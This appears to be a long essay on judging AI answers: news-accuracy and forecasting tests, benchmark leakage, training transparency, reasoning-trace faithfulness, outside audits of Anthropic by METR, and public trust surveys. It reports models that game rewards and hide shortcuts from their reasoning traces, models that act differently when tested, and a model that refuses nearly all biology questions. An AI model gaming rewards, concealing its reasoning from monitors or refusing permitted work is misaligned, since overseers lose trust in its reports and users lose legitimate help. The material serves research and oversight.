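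The sample is large enough to compare the four assistants on these questions, since all four received the same ones. It is weaker evidence about news questions in general, because there were only 30 and some were much harder than others. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A different set of 30 questions could easily have changed the overall rate by several percentage points.

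The journalists could also have been biased, because they worked for organisations that compete with AI assistants for audiences and want more control over how assistants use their reporting. Hiding the assistants' names made the comparison between them fairer, but it couldn't stop a journalist from judging all four too harshly. The broadcasters' project teams rechecked every significant problem that a journalist reported, which catches false alarms but not errors the journalist overlooked.

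The figures are also old. In the BBC's own data, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in its first study, published in February 2025, to 37% in this one. ChatGPT's default model had changed from GPT-4o to a version of GPT-5 by the time the report came out in October. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 45% figure in July 2026.

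### Questions about the day's news

A more recent test of news answers produced much better scores. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions over two weeks in February 2026. Each day's questions came from that day's articles on six BBC regional services, which supplied the correct answers within hours of the events. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4% and GPT-5 85.0%. GPT-4o mini, the oldest and smallest model, got 69.0%.

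These scores don't contradict the broadcasters' results, because a multiple-choice answer can't mislead anyone by leaving out context. Multiple choice also makes the questions easier. When the chatbots had to answer in their own words, their scores fell by 16–17% on average. Without web search, they still chose the right option 51–61% of the time, although the events had happened after their training and guessing would be right 20% of the time. The wrong options must often have been easy to rule out.

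Accuracy fell far more when Suzgun and colleagues changed a detail in some questions to introduce a false premise, as a person who half-remembers a story might. Models that had scored 88–96% on well-formed questions scored 19–70% on these, and the most vulnerable accepted the invented detail 64% of the time. Accuracy was also lower in Hindi (79%) than in the other languages (89–91%). Models answering Hindi questions cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet, and failures to find the right source caused over 70% of errors across the study.

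Gemini 3 Flash both wrote the questions and came first, leading Grok by only 0.6 points. Suzgun and colleagues warn against reading much into gaps that small.

### The NPR and NewsGuard test

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test that the American broadcaster ran in mid-July 2026 with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. They took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic monastery, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine, and the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed it. They put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, and to the search engines Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex.

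NPR judged each answer against NewsGuard's fact-checks on three criteria: whether it began with an accurate yes or no or by challenging the false premise, whether it accurately analysed the premise or its sources at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. An answer that met all three was rated a "debunk", one that met none a "fail", and anything in between "muddled". The six chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the stories on average, and all of them rejected the one about the monastery.

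For the comparison with search engines, NPR counted an answer as a failure only if it did not challenge the falsehood at all. A page of search results failed if its only relevant links repeated the falsehood uncritically. By this measure, chatbots failed less often than ordinary search results, while the AI summaries above those results failed more often. Among the summaries, Google's debunked most of the stories, Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between.

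A page of search results passed if it had one sound link, even if a reader would have clicked on another. This makes the chatbots' lead more impressive, but the measure was lenient towards them too. Asked about a fake report that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to a French magazine that had never published it. It didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. The answer didn't debunk the claim, though that caveat kept it from being a complete failure.

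Thirty answers from each chatbot are enough to describe the six as a group but too few to rank them. A chatbot that debunked claims in three-quarters of its 30 answers could have a true rate anywhere from about 57% to 87%, and the range should be wider because the questions came in pairs. Bing produced summaries for fewer than half of the questions, so its poor result is based on fewer than 15 answers.

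Google objected that such queries are rare and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links. The first point is fair, so NPR's figures shouldn't be read as error rates for everyday questions. They might also understate how often the tools fail on very new falsehoods, since NewsGuard had already investigated all 15 stories. The researcher Morgan Wack told NPR that AI tools do worse when reliable sources are scarce.

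A trial by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found 39 major AI errors in five months. Some chatbots gave corrected answers days later, often citing Full Fact's articles. The people who supply the correct answers for a test may therefore be improving the chatbots' answers too. Any test built from published fact-checks also leaves out claims that nobody has checked yet.

Results also vary with which stories are circulating. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that leading chatbots repeated false claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% of the time in August 2025. But NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) puts the rate at 20% for July, with one more chatbot in the sample. Most of the year's apparent decline in accuracy therefore happened in a single month, which suggests harder claims at least as much as worse chatbots.

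Asking the same questions repeatedly removes that source of variation. In Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact-checkers asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. No chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind the most sensitive questions, but some gave outdated figures as current or presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Repetition also shows whether answers stay the same from day to day, which a single round of testing cannot show.

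### Forecasts

Testers check forecasts against what later happens. Nobody can leak the correct answers to a model in advance, but testers may have to wait weeks or months for them. The usual measure is the Brier score, which, unlike a count of right answers, penalises false confidence. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a 70% chance of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry, while answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

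ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have unusually good forecasting records. According to Epoch AI, some of its questions come from prediction markets, and a program generates the rest from databases of things like share prices. In an earlier round, the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 and the superforecasters scored 0.081 (lower is better). At that point, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* projected that AI would draw level in late 2026. Its later *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that this has probably happened.

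The institute cautions that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. AI systems now answer different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty. The margins of error also overlap, and the institute thinks the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, disputes the claim. Its *Not So Fast* objects that some of the "market" questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest on record, can be settled from a database and are unlike the novel political questions its clients ask. Its earlier *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* pointed out that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters in March 2026 but only one still did in April,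 after more questions had resolved. It also put the best AI's score on market questions at about 0.059, against 0.039 for superforecasters, and called this an error about 50% larger. That percentage is correct but makes the gap sound bigger than it is, because forecasters would get those scores by always giving 76% and 80% respectively to whatever turned out to happen.

Comparing forecasts with the market price, which forecasters see before they answer, is more revealing. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of 527 ForecastBench entries did significantly worse on market questions than they would have by copying that price. After a correction for the number of entries tested, none did significantly better. Without the correction, the only entries that did were the superforecasters' median forecast and an AI entry called Cassi, which scored one point higher on a 100-point scale. This supports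 parity for the best AI system, but not for most of the others.

Shorter forecasting contests give weaker evidence of skill. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites a calculation in which a perfect forecaster loses a 50-question tournament to a noticeably worse one 24% of the time. The forecasting platform Metaculus has run repeated contests instead. Its professional forecasters beat a team of the best bots in all four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, but those bots are now more than a year old.

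### How scores go wrong

A correctly calculated score can still mislead if test questions leaked into the model's training data, because the model may recite answers it couldn't otherwise have given. Epoch suspects this happened with Qwen3-Max-Instruct on SimpleQA Verified. Artificial Analysis keeps some of its questions private as a safeguard. Across 86 models, net scores on its public and private questions differed by an average of 0.2 points, which is good evidence that leaks of the public questions haven't distorted its ranking. It is weaker evidence that the private questions haven't leaked, because testing a closed model means sending them to its developer's servers.

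Developers can also fix the wrong answers that a test finds. Google said it had already updated some of the answers in NPR's test, and the failed queries that NPR shared with Microsoft no longer produce an AI summary. These changes help anyone who asks the same questions, but repeating the test with the same 30 questions would show an improvement even if the systems were no better at recognising propaganda.

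Selective reporting can also inflate scores. Chatbot Arena is a popular ranking based on visitors' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that a few companies could test many private versions of a model there and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good, the highest score would still be about two standard errors above their true level. Other rankings collect scores that companies report themselves. All 44 scores that LLM Stats lists for the original SimpleQA test are self-reported, and none has been verified.

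A model's published score may include another model's answers. Claude Fable 5, for example, passes some questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that Artificial Analysis included the older model's answers in Fable's results, while Vals AI, another tester, published one set of scores that included them and a second that counted every refusal as a failure. The blended score is closer to what an average user gets, but it would badly mislead a biologist, because Vals AI found that Fable refused nearly all biology questions.

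Some tests don't measure what their names suggest. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks. Many were meant to measure something broad, such as reasoning or safety, but didn't define it clearly, and only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. A multiple-choice news test can also mislead, though less seriously, if people read its score as the share of news answers they can believe. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test, so a good score may not carry over to ordinary use.

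### Openness about testing

An AI system's track record depends on the process used to compile it. Someone chose the questions, decided what counted as an error and picked which results to publish, and any of those choices can make a poor system look good. People who trust a system because of its record are therefore also trusting whoever compiled the record. If that was the company selling the system, they still have to trust the company to have tested its own model fairly.

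Defenders of track records can accept all this and still argue that only the testing needs to be open, so nobody has to look inside the model. The broadcasters, NPR and Suzgun's team all tested commercial systems from the outside, much as ordinary users would use them, and no company had to disclose its training methods. Suzgun and colleagues also released their code, questions and results, so anyone who doubts their scores can recalculate them. Readers can see from the EBU's published counts that Gemini had the fewest significant factual inaccuracies.

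The reply works for most of these faults, but outsiders can't discover on their own whether a question was in the training data, how many unpublished versions a company tried, or whether the model has changed since they tested it. They need the company to tell them, or an auditor with access to its records. Full Fact cites the head of Microsoft AI as saying there is now broad agreement on letting independent auditors into AI companies to verify safety. Auditors of accuracy would need some of the same access, though they could do much of their work by searching training data and checking version logs, without understanding how the model reaches its answers.

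Publishing a test's questions lets others check the grading, but it also lets developers train their models on them. Forecasts and same-day news questions largely avoid this conflict, because testers need new questions anyway by the time the old ones are published. Questions about drug doses or tenancy law go out of date more slowly, so test makers have to keep some of them secret and let an independent auditor check the grading.

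## How much of an AI system's production process can be inspected

Suppose a woman who takes lisinopril for high blood pressure asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee, and it tells her she can. Taking the two together can harm the kidneys and weaken lisinopril's effect, so a careful pharmacist would have warned her. An accuracy test could catch this mistake but wouldn't explain it. The mistake might have come from any of seven layers of the production process.

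| Layer | How it could have caused the mistake | Who could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The model learned from forum posts by people who took both without trouble | Anyone who can search the data |
| Training method | Raters gave higher marks to short, reassuring answers | Staff who know how the company set up the training |
| Written rules | A rule discourages warnings about common medicines | Anyone, if the company publishes its rules |
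| Retrieved sources | The system looked up a page about paracetamol | Anyone who opens the link |
| Reasoning trace | The model wrote that it had ruled out interactions, and relied on this, without looking any up | Researchers who compare traces with behaviour |
| Internal computation | The model handles ibuprofen and paracetamol as nearly the same thing | Specialists with access to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts |
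| Review and correction | A pharmacist reported the mistake in March and nobody fixed it | Company staff, or an auditor who sees the complaints |

### Training data and training methods

Outsiders know little about the first two layers of most commercial systems. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, for example, lists the kinds of data the company used late in training, such as instructions paired with responses, human preferences, and curated solutions to mathematics problems. It also mentions "novel reinforcement learning techniques", meaning new ways to train a model by rewarding good results. Readers can't work out from this what the training data contained about ibuprofen or what kinds of answers the training rewarded.

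Other companies have been no more open. Fortune reported in 2025 that Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as short as a Gemini 2.5 Pro card that a governance expert had criticised as meagre. OpenAI released no technical safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model.

Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the broadest survey of what AI developers disclose. They score developers on 100 indicators, with a point for each kind of information a company makes public. In the third edition, from December 2025, the average score was 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Companies were most secretive about their training data, the computing power they used, and what happens once people start using their models.

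The earlier score of 58 and the later score of 40 aren't directly comparable, because the researchers added new indicators and companies in between. Companies also earn points for disclosing information regardless of what it shows, so IBM's score is no evidence that its models answer more accurately than xAI's.

Full disclosure is possible. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data and code for its OLMo models, along with a tool that finds passages in the data matching a model's output word for word. A pharmacist could use it to search for forum posts with the same wording as the bad advice. Finding one wouldn't prove that it caused the mistake, because a model learns from trillions of words and may have picked up the same idea from thousands of pages. To confirm the cause, someone would have to remove those pages and retrain the model, which few people outside a large company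 can afford.

### Written rules

Rules are much easier to inspect, because anyone can read them. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness, on which the other four build, means that a model should serve what people value, within limits OpenAI sets and under human oversight. People's instructions are usually the best guide to what they value. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company's announcement, says the change was made because more capable models need judgement for situations their instructions don't cover. OpenAI also dropped much of the detailed guidance on style.

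Broad values suit unforeseen questions better than detailed rules do, but they are harder to test. If a rule required the model to mention every serious drug interaction, a tester could ask about 500 pairs of medicines and count the omissions. With a broad value such as care, two testers could easily disagree about whether a breezy answer about ibuprofen shows enough of it. A system may also be following instructions that aren't in the published text, as Grok was when a line was missing from its published prompts.

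### Whether an answer came from its sources

Many chatbots search the web before answering and cite what they find, so a user can open a link and check whether the page supports the sentence. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang had people do this for four AI search engines. The cited pages fully supported only about half of the sentences, and about a quarter of the citations did not support the sentence they accompanied. Those systems are now old, but users can repeat the check on new ones.

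It is harder to tell whether the model used the page at all. It may have settled on an answer from its training and then found a page that agreed, which Jonas Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) they found that up to 57% of the citations in their experiments were unfaithful in this sense. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means having a model look things up before it answers.)

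If the page is a good drug reference and does support the answer, the woman with the sore knee has a good reason to believe it, however the model arrived there. But when pages vary in quality, it matters whether the system read them before or after settling on its answer, even though the reader sees the same link either way. Suppose a system that has already made up its answer can find a page that agrees 95% of the time when the answer is true and 80% of the time when it is false. Finding such a page is then only about 1.2 times as likely when the answer is true as when it is false. If the system had instead read a fair selection of pages first, they might have supported that answer 90% of the time if it was true and 20% if it was false, a ratio of 4.5 to 1.

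Ordinary software can log every page a system opens without relying on the model's own account, but the log doesn't show which pages affected the answer. To find out, a tester can replace a page with an edited copy that gives the opposite advice. If the system still gives the same answer and cites the page, the answer was not based on that page.

### Whether reasoning traces give the real reasons

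A reasoning trace seems to be the best evidence of how a model reached its answer, but users don't always see it. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it showed users a summary instead of the full trace. Researchers with access to full traces have tested whether the traces mention what influenced the answer.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes a test of whether models' reasoning traces mention what influenced their answers. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions, sometimes with a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether the trace mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. The researchers also trained models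 on tasks where a flaw let them earn rewards for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most of these tasks they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of their traces.

Traces may still be useful despite these results. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, but when a problem is too hard to solve without written steps, the trace has to include some of the reasoning that produces the answer. Google DeepMind researchers found in 2025 that models working on such problems had trouble hiding their intentions from a monitor.

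Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, suggests that this safeguard is weakening ("chain of thought" is another name for the trace). The OpenAI study measured how well models can solve problems without writing out their reasoning, because a model that doesn't need the trace may reveal less in it. It also measured how well models can control what they write in the trace when asked to. Models that were better at predicting text before further training did better without a trace, and some design changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase control over the trace. Both measures are imperfect stand-ins for how easy a model is to monitor, but based on them, the researchers expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their traces.

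The trend isn't uniform. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older model, had more control over its trace than any model available in October 2026. Nobody knew this when the model was released because the test didn't exist yet.

### Google's accidental penalty

Companies can unintentionally make a model's reasoning traces less informative. In October 2026, Google described a training run in which this happened. Models in training sometimes find ways to score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model asked to write a program that sorts names might memorise the names in the test. Google penalised such shortcuts, but in this run the penalty accidentally applied to the model's reasoning trace as well, so the model could lose points for mentioning a shortcut there.

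Cheng quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the traces, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A rough calculation shows how misleading the traces had become. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, as their telltale features did, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46. Someone who counted only the openly mentioned shortcuts would have seen a slight drop in cheating, from 89 to 80, and someone who counted suspicious words would have seen a large one.

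Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty no longer covered the reasoning. In that run, the amount of talk about hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence. It is weaker evidence about why hacking increased, since models can learn more shortcuts as training continues, with or without the penalty. The run was also small and not part of any model that Google released. But OpenAI researchers had already produced the same effect on purpose in 2025, when they penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat and it learned to cheat without writing about them.

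*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the incident as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. This is awkward for anyone who wants to make AI systems answerable for how they reason. Training can produce bland traces, much as O'Neill's head teacher writes a bland reference because the parents will read it. If a regulator fined companies for every trace that mentioned a forbidden consideration, companies might find it cheapest to train models to stop mentioning it.

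### Inside the model

The computation itself consists of billions of arithmetic operations. Nobody reads these as they would read text, so they can't be tidied up for readers. Only the developer and anyone it gives access can study the operations of a closed model, but anyone with the skill and hardware can study those of an open-weight model, whose developer has released the weights.

In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic described how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the approximate sum while another computed the last digit. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school, which was not the method it had used.

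Specialists can sometimes catch a false account by looking inside the model. In 2025, Anthropic's methods gave its researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and understanding a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours. That is too slow to help a patient who needs an answer tonight, but it might help an investigator find out why the same mistake keeps happening.

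### Inspection by a trusted third party

A company's review and correction procedures are mostly visible only to its staff. One compromise is to let trusted outsiders see what the public can't. Anthropic publishes risk reports about its models, but some of the evidence is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that it therefore gives outside evaluators deep access and has them publish their conclusions. It holds that evaluators should own no equity in the company they evaluate.

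The most thorough example so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, examined how much faster Anthropic's models were improving and how much of the speedup came from AI's help with the research. That is a different question from whether Claude's answers are true, but an auditor of training data or of complaints about wrong answers would face similar problems.

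*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR saw between August 12 and October 29: test scores for unreleased models, internal measurements of training runs, and interviews with researchers. METR did not try the unreleased models and had not asked to. Its staff mostly concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

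Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where a redaction mattered.

The evidence that is still public doesn't settle whether progress has roughly doubled. Brinsa reports that METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gave a figure of 1.9, but other assumptions about how hard the tasks were gave figures from 1.1, which would mean almost no change, to 2.9. Most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. A reader who believes that progress has roughly doubled is therefore relying on METR's word, and METR itself wrote that readers had to do so "much more than would be ideal".

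METR's assessment, like that of Goldman's second expert, is evidence only if different facts would probably have changed it. METR has some record of disagreeing with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey was too small and badly framed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic had supplied private material for that review too, including five passages missing from the public report. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

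The private material also gave readers a more precise account of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, with a higher true figure plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator. The public statement was not false, but most readers would have taken it to mean something lower than 1.97. Anthropic's staff had also said in informal polls that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence and not as a measure of the company's progress.

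METR's independence has limits. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but that AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. An evaluator that will need access again has a reason to avoid displeasing those companies. It's harder to say which conclusion Anthropic would have preferred here, because it was about to sell shares, and a finding of rapid progress might please investors as much as it alarmed regulators.

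The terms of a review also affect what people can infer from it. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It didn't, and it made no redactions. An honest, favourable review is no less believable because the company could have vetoed it, but when no review appears, readers can't tell whether none was done or an unfavourable one was vetoed. A series of favourable reviews is also weaker evidence if others might have been vetoed.

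An inspector may also have too little access to reach any conclusion. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute could not properly test the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards, so the public had only OpenAI's word that they worked.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues for more than a trusted verdict. Accountants can check a company's books against settled standards, but none exist for the risk of losing control of AI, so evaluators have to use their judgement. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks the field can't develop standards if that judgement stays opaque. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards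 Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report, but wants Congress to subpoena the full version. That would add a second reader with different interests from METR's, which would help a good deal even if the public never sees the evidence.

### Systems built from steps that people can check

None of the systems in these inspections was designed to be inspected. In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, then at the research nonprofit Ought, proposed a different kind of system, for which developers would break a task into steps that people understand and would supervise each one. Most machine learning instead rewards a system for its final results, however it got them.

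A system built this way might answer the ibuprofen question by listing the patient's medicines, looking up each pair in a drug reference, copying out the relevant sentence, judging how serious the risk is and then writing the answer. A pharmacist could check any of the five steps separately. If each step is right 98% of the time and any mistake makes the answer wrong, the system is right only about 90% of the time. The design therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy, but it lets people find the faulty step and fix it.

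Stuhlmüller and Byun gave two main arguments for their method. First, it works for questions such as long-range forecasts and policy decisions, where nobody can score the results in time. Second, a powerful system trained only on results may learn to make the measured results look good at people's expense. They also feared that developers would find it hard to give up training on results once they depended on it.

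Early results were encouraging. Ought reported in 2023 that finding and improving weak steps raised a system's accuracy at describing the placebos used in clinical trials from 25% to 65%. Its research assistant, Elicit, which splits a literature review into stages such as searching, screening and extracting data, became a separate company that year. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), OpenAI researchers had people label about 800,000 steps in solutions to mathematics problems and trained a model to spot bad ones. When this model picked the best of many attempted solutions, it chose a correct one for 78% of problems, compared with 72% for a model trained only on final answers.

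The industry nevertheless mostly chose to reward final answers rather than individual reasoning steps. When the Chinese company DeepSeek described its R1 model in 2025, it listed step-by-step scoring among its unsuccessful attempts. It had found that steps in general reasoning were hard to define and hard to judge, and that the system being trained could learn to exploit the model scoring them. R1 instead learned to reason largely from rewards for correct final answers.

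Google's accident strengthens DeepSeek's last point, since rewarding steps for looking right can produce steps that look right but aren't. Ought's design is less exposed to this danger if each step is a separate model call that receives only the previous step's written output. Everything that reaches the answer then passes through text that people can read. The inside of each call remains opaque, but each call produces only a small piece of work for a person to check.

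### Judging the process once AI outperforms people

Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), most of them from Google DeepMind, argue in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that inspection of this kind will become more important. People can score an AI system's answers only where they can establish the right ones. As systems outperform people, human review of their work may become obsolete, so evaluation has to shift from the accuracy of outputs to the qualities of the process. The three qualities they propose are demonstrable competence, falsifiability, and epistemically virtuous behaviour.

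The first step of the argument does not always hold, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Nobody at Anthropic had to be better than Claude at operator theory to confirm its counterexample to the invariant subspace problem. Anyone can score a forecast once the event has happened. The argument applies to questions where people whom an AI outperforms also can't check its answers, such as which of two economic policies will do more good over 30 years.

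For those questions, it matters a great deal whether the visible process is the one that produced the answer. Suppose an evaluator infers that a model's policy recommendation came from careful thought because its trace includes a comparison of the evidence on both sides and expressions of doubt. In Google's run, the traces became cleaner while the behaviour became worse, so that inference could have led an evaluator to prefer the model when it was most deceptive.

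But part of the proposal still holds, because a model's stated reasons can be falsifiable even if they aren't a faithful trace of how it reached its answer. If people can check those reasons and find them strong enough to support the answer, they can accept it on that basis. Similarly, a mathematician may find a theorem by a lucky guess and publish a proof that bears no resemblance to the discovery, and the proof is just as valid.

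In *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, Lumbroso (2026) proposes a way to test reasons that people can't verify directly. Each important choice should come with a statement of what would have changed it. A model that advises a patient against ibuprofen because they take lisinopril might add that it would have approved the drug for a healthy adult taking no other medicines. A third party can then change the patient's details and see whether the advice changes as predicted. The test isn't meant to show what the model actually computed. Most of the supporting cases are Lumbroso's own projects, so the method still needs a controlled trial. A model that recognised the test could also behave differently outside it.

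The surviving part of the argument therefore looks a lot like an appeal to track record. People measure competence on questions they can score. Virtues such as admitting doubt count in a system's favour only if they accompany true answers on those questions, and people must then assume that the link holds on harder ones. Marchal and colleagues might not object, since they accept that a system's outputs can be justified as long as it reliably tracks the truth.

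Unfaithful reasons do more damage when an answer decides something about a person. Suppose a system refuses a claimant's benefit and cites a missing payslip, when the real reason was the claimant's postcode. The claimant sends in the payslip, and the system refuses again, citing some other reason. Every refusal comes with an explanation and a right of appeal, but no appeal can succeed because the claimant never gets to dispute the use of their postcode.

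## What makes people trust an AI answer

Psychologists can test whether people trust an AI answer. Experiments on attitudes can't settle whether people should trust it, because that depends on how likely the answer is to be true and on what its makers owe them. A claimant who is given a false reason for a refusal, for example, may still find it convincing.

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) explains that researchers also distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a choice about what to do. Someone may distrust a chatbot's medical advice but follow it because the doctor's office is closed.

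### Trading openness for accuracy

People may say they value both accuracy and transparency highly, so asking them directly reveals little about which they would give up. In a conjoint study, they instead choose between packages of features, and researchers infer from those choices how much each feature matters to them.

König and colleagues, in *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement*, ran two such studies with more than 3,000 people in Germany. Each respondent made ten choices. Each time they saw two versions of an algorithm that predicts burglaries, and could pick either one or neither. The versions differed in four ways:

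- the algorithm predicted 5%, 10% or 15% of burglaries;
- only the company that made it knew how it worked, or the police did too, or independent experts had tested it thoroughly;
- the people affected had no say in it, gave their opinions, or gave their consent;
- it cost each household €6, €12 or €18 a year.

In the second study, some respondents judged an algorithm that predicts skin cancer, and some saw success rates of 85%, 90% and 95%.

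A statistical model gives each feature a score and adds up the scores for each version. The odds that someone picks version X over version Y are then

e^(total for X − total for Y).

In the first study, each extra percentage point of burglaries predicted added about 0.15 to the total. Transparency added about 0.68, the same as 4.5 extra percentage points. If the only difference between two versions is that the police understand one of them, about 66% of the people who pick either will pick that one. If the version the police understand predicts 5% of burglaries and the secret one predicts 15%, about 70% will pick the secret one.

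In the second study, transparency added about 4 points when success rates were low and just over 6 when they were high. Respondents valued thorough testing by independent experts no more than they valued the police's own knowledge of the system, though independent testing is a much stronger safeguard.

König and colleagues conclude that people will trade away transparency for small gains in effectiveness. But respondents wanted quite a lot in return, since the gains are small only in percentage points. Going from 5% to 9.5% nearly doubles the number of burglaries the police can foresee, and going from 85% to 91% reduces missed cancers from 15 in every 100 to 9.

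They also saw no information about false alarms. An algorithm that predicted a burglary on every street would correctly predict 100% of burglaries but would be useless. So people who put accuracy first can choose badly if the accuracy figure leaves out the kind of error that matters.

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) found a similar preference in seven studies with 2,475 people in the US and the UK. People wanted AI to be explainable when they didn't have to give anything up for it. A representative sample of Americans rated the importance of explainability at 3.7 out of 5 on average across many uses of AI. In another survey, parole decisions got some of the highest ratings and organising photos got the lowest. Explainability remained important to people even when the AI was 90% accurate.

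The researchers then asked people to move a slider between a "completely accurate" AI that nobody could explain and a "completely explainable" one that was not at all accurate. On average, people favoured accuracy. They favoured it slightly more when the stakes were high or when the AI was allocating something scarce, such as vaccines, even though they had rated explanations as most important in those cases.

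The average answer was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint. That is a weak preference for accuracy, given that an AI with no accuracy is useless however well anyone can explain it. Even that may be an overstatement, because the instructions described accuracy as making fewer mistakes, which Nussberger and colleagues admit might have made it more appealing.

### Two citizens' juries

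People who have more time to think may draw finer distinctions. van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, studied two citizens' juries that met in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each had 18 members, who spent five days hearing expert witnesses and discussing the evidence. They then voted on which of three systems should make decisions in four situations:

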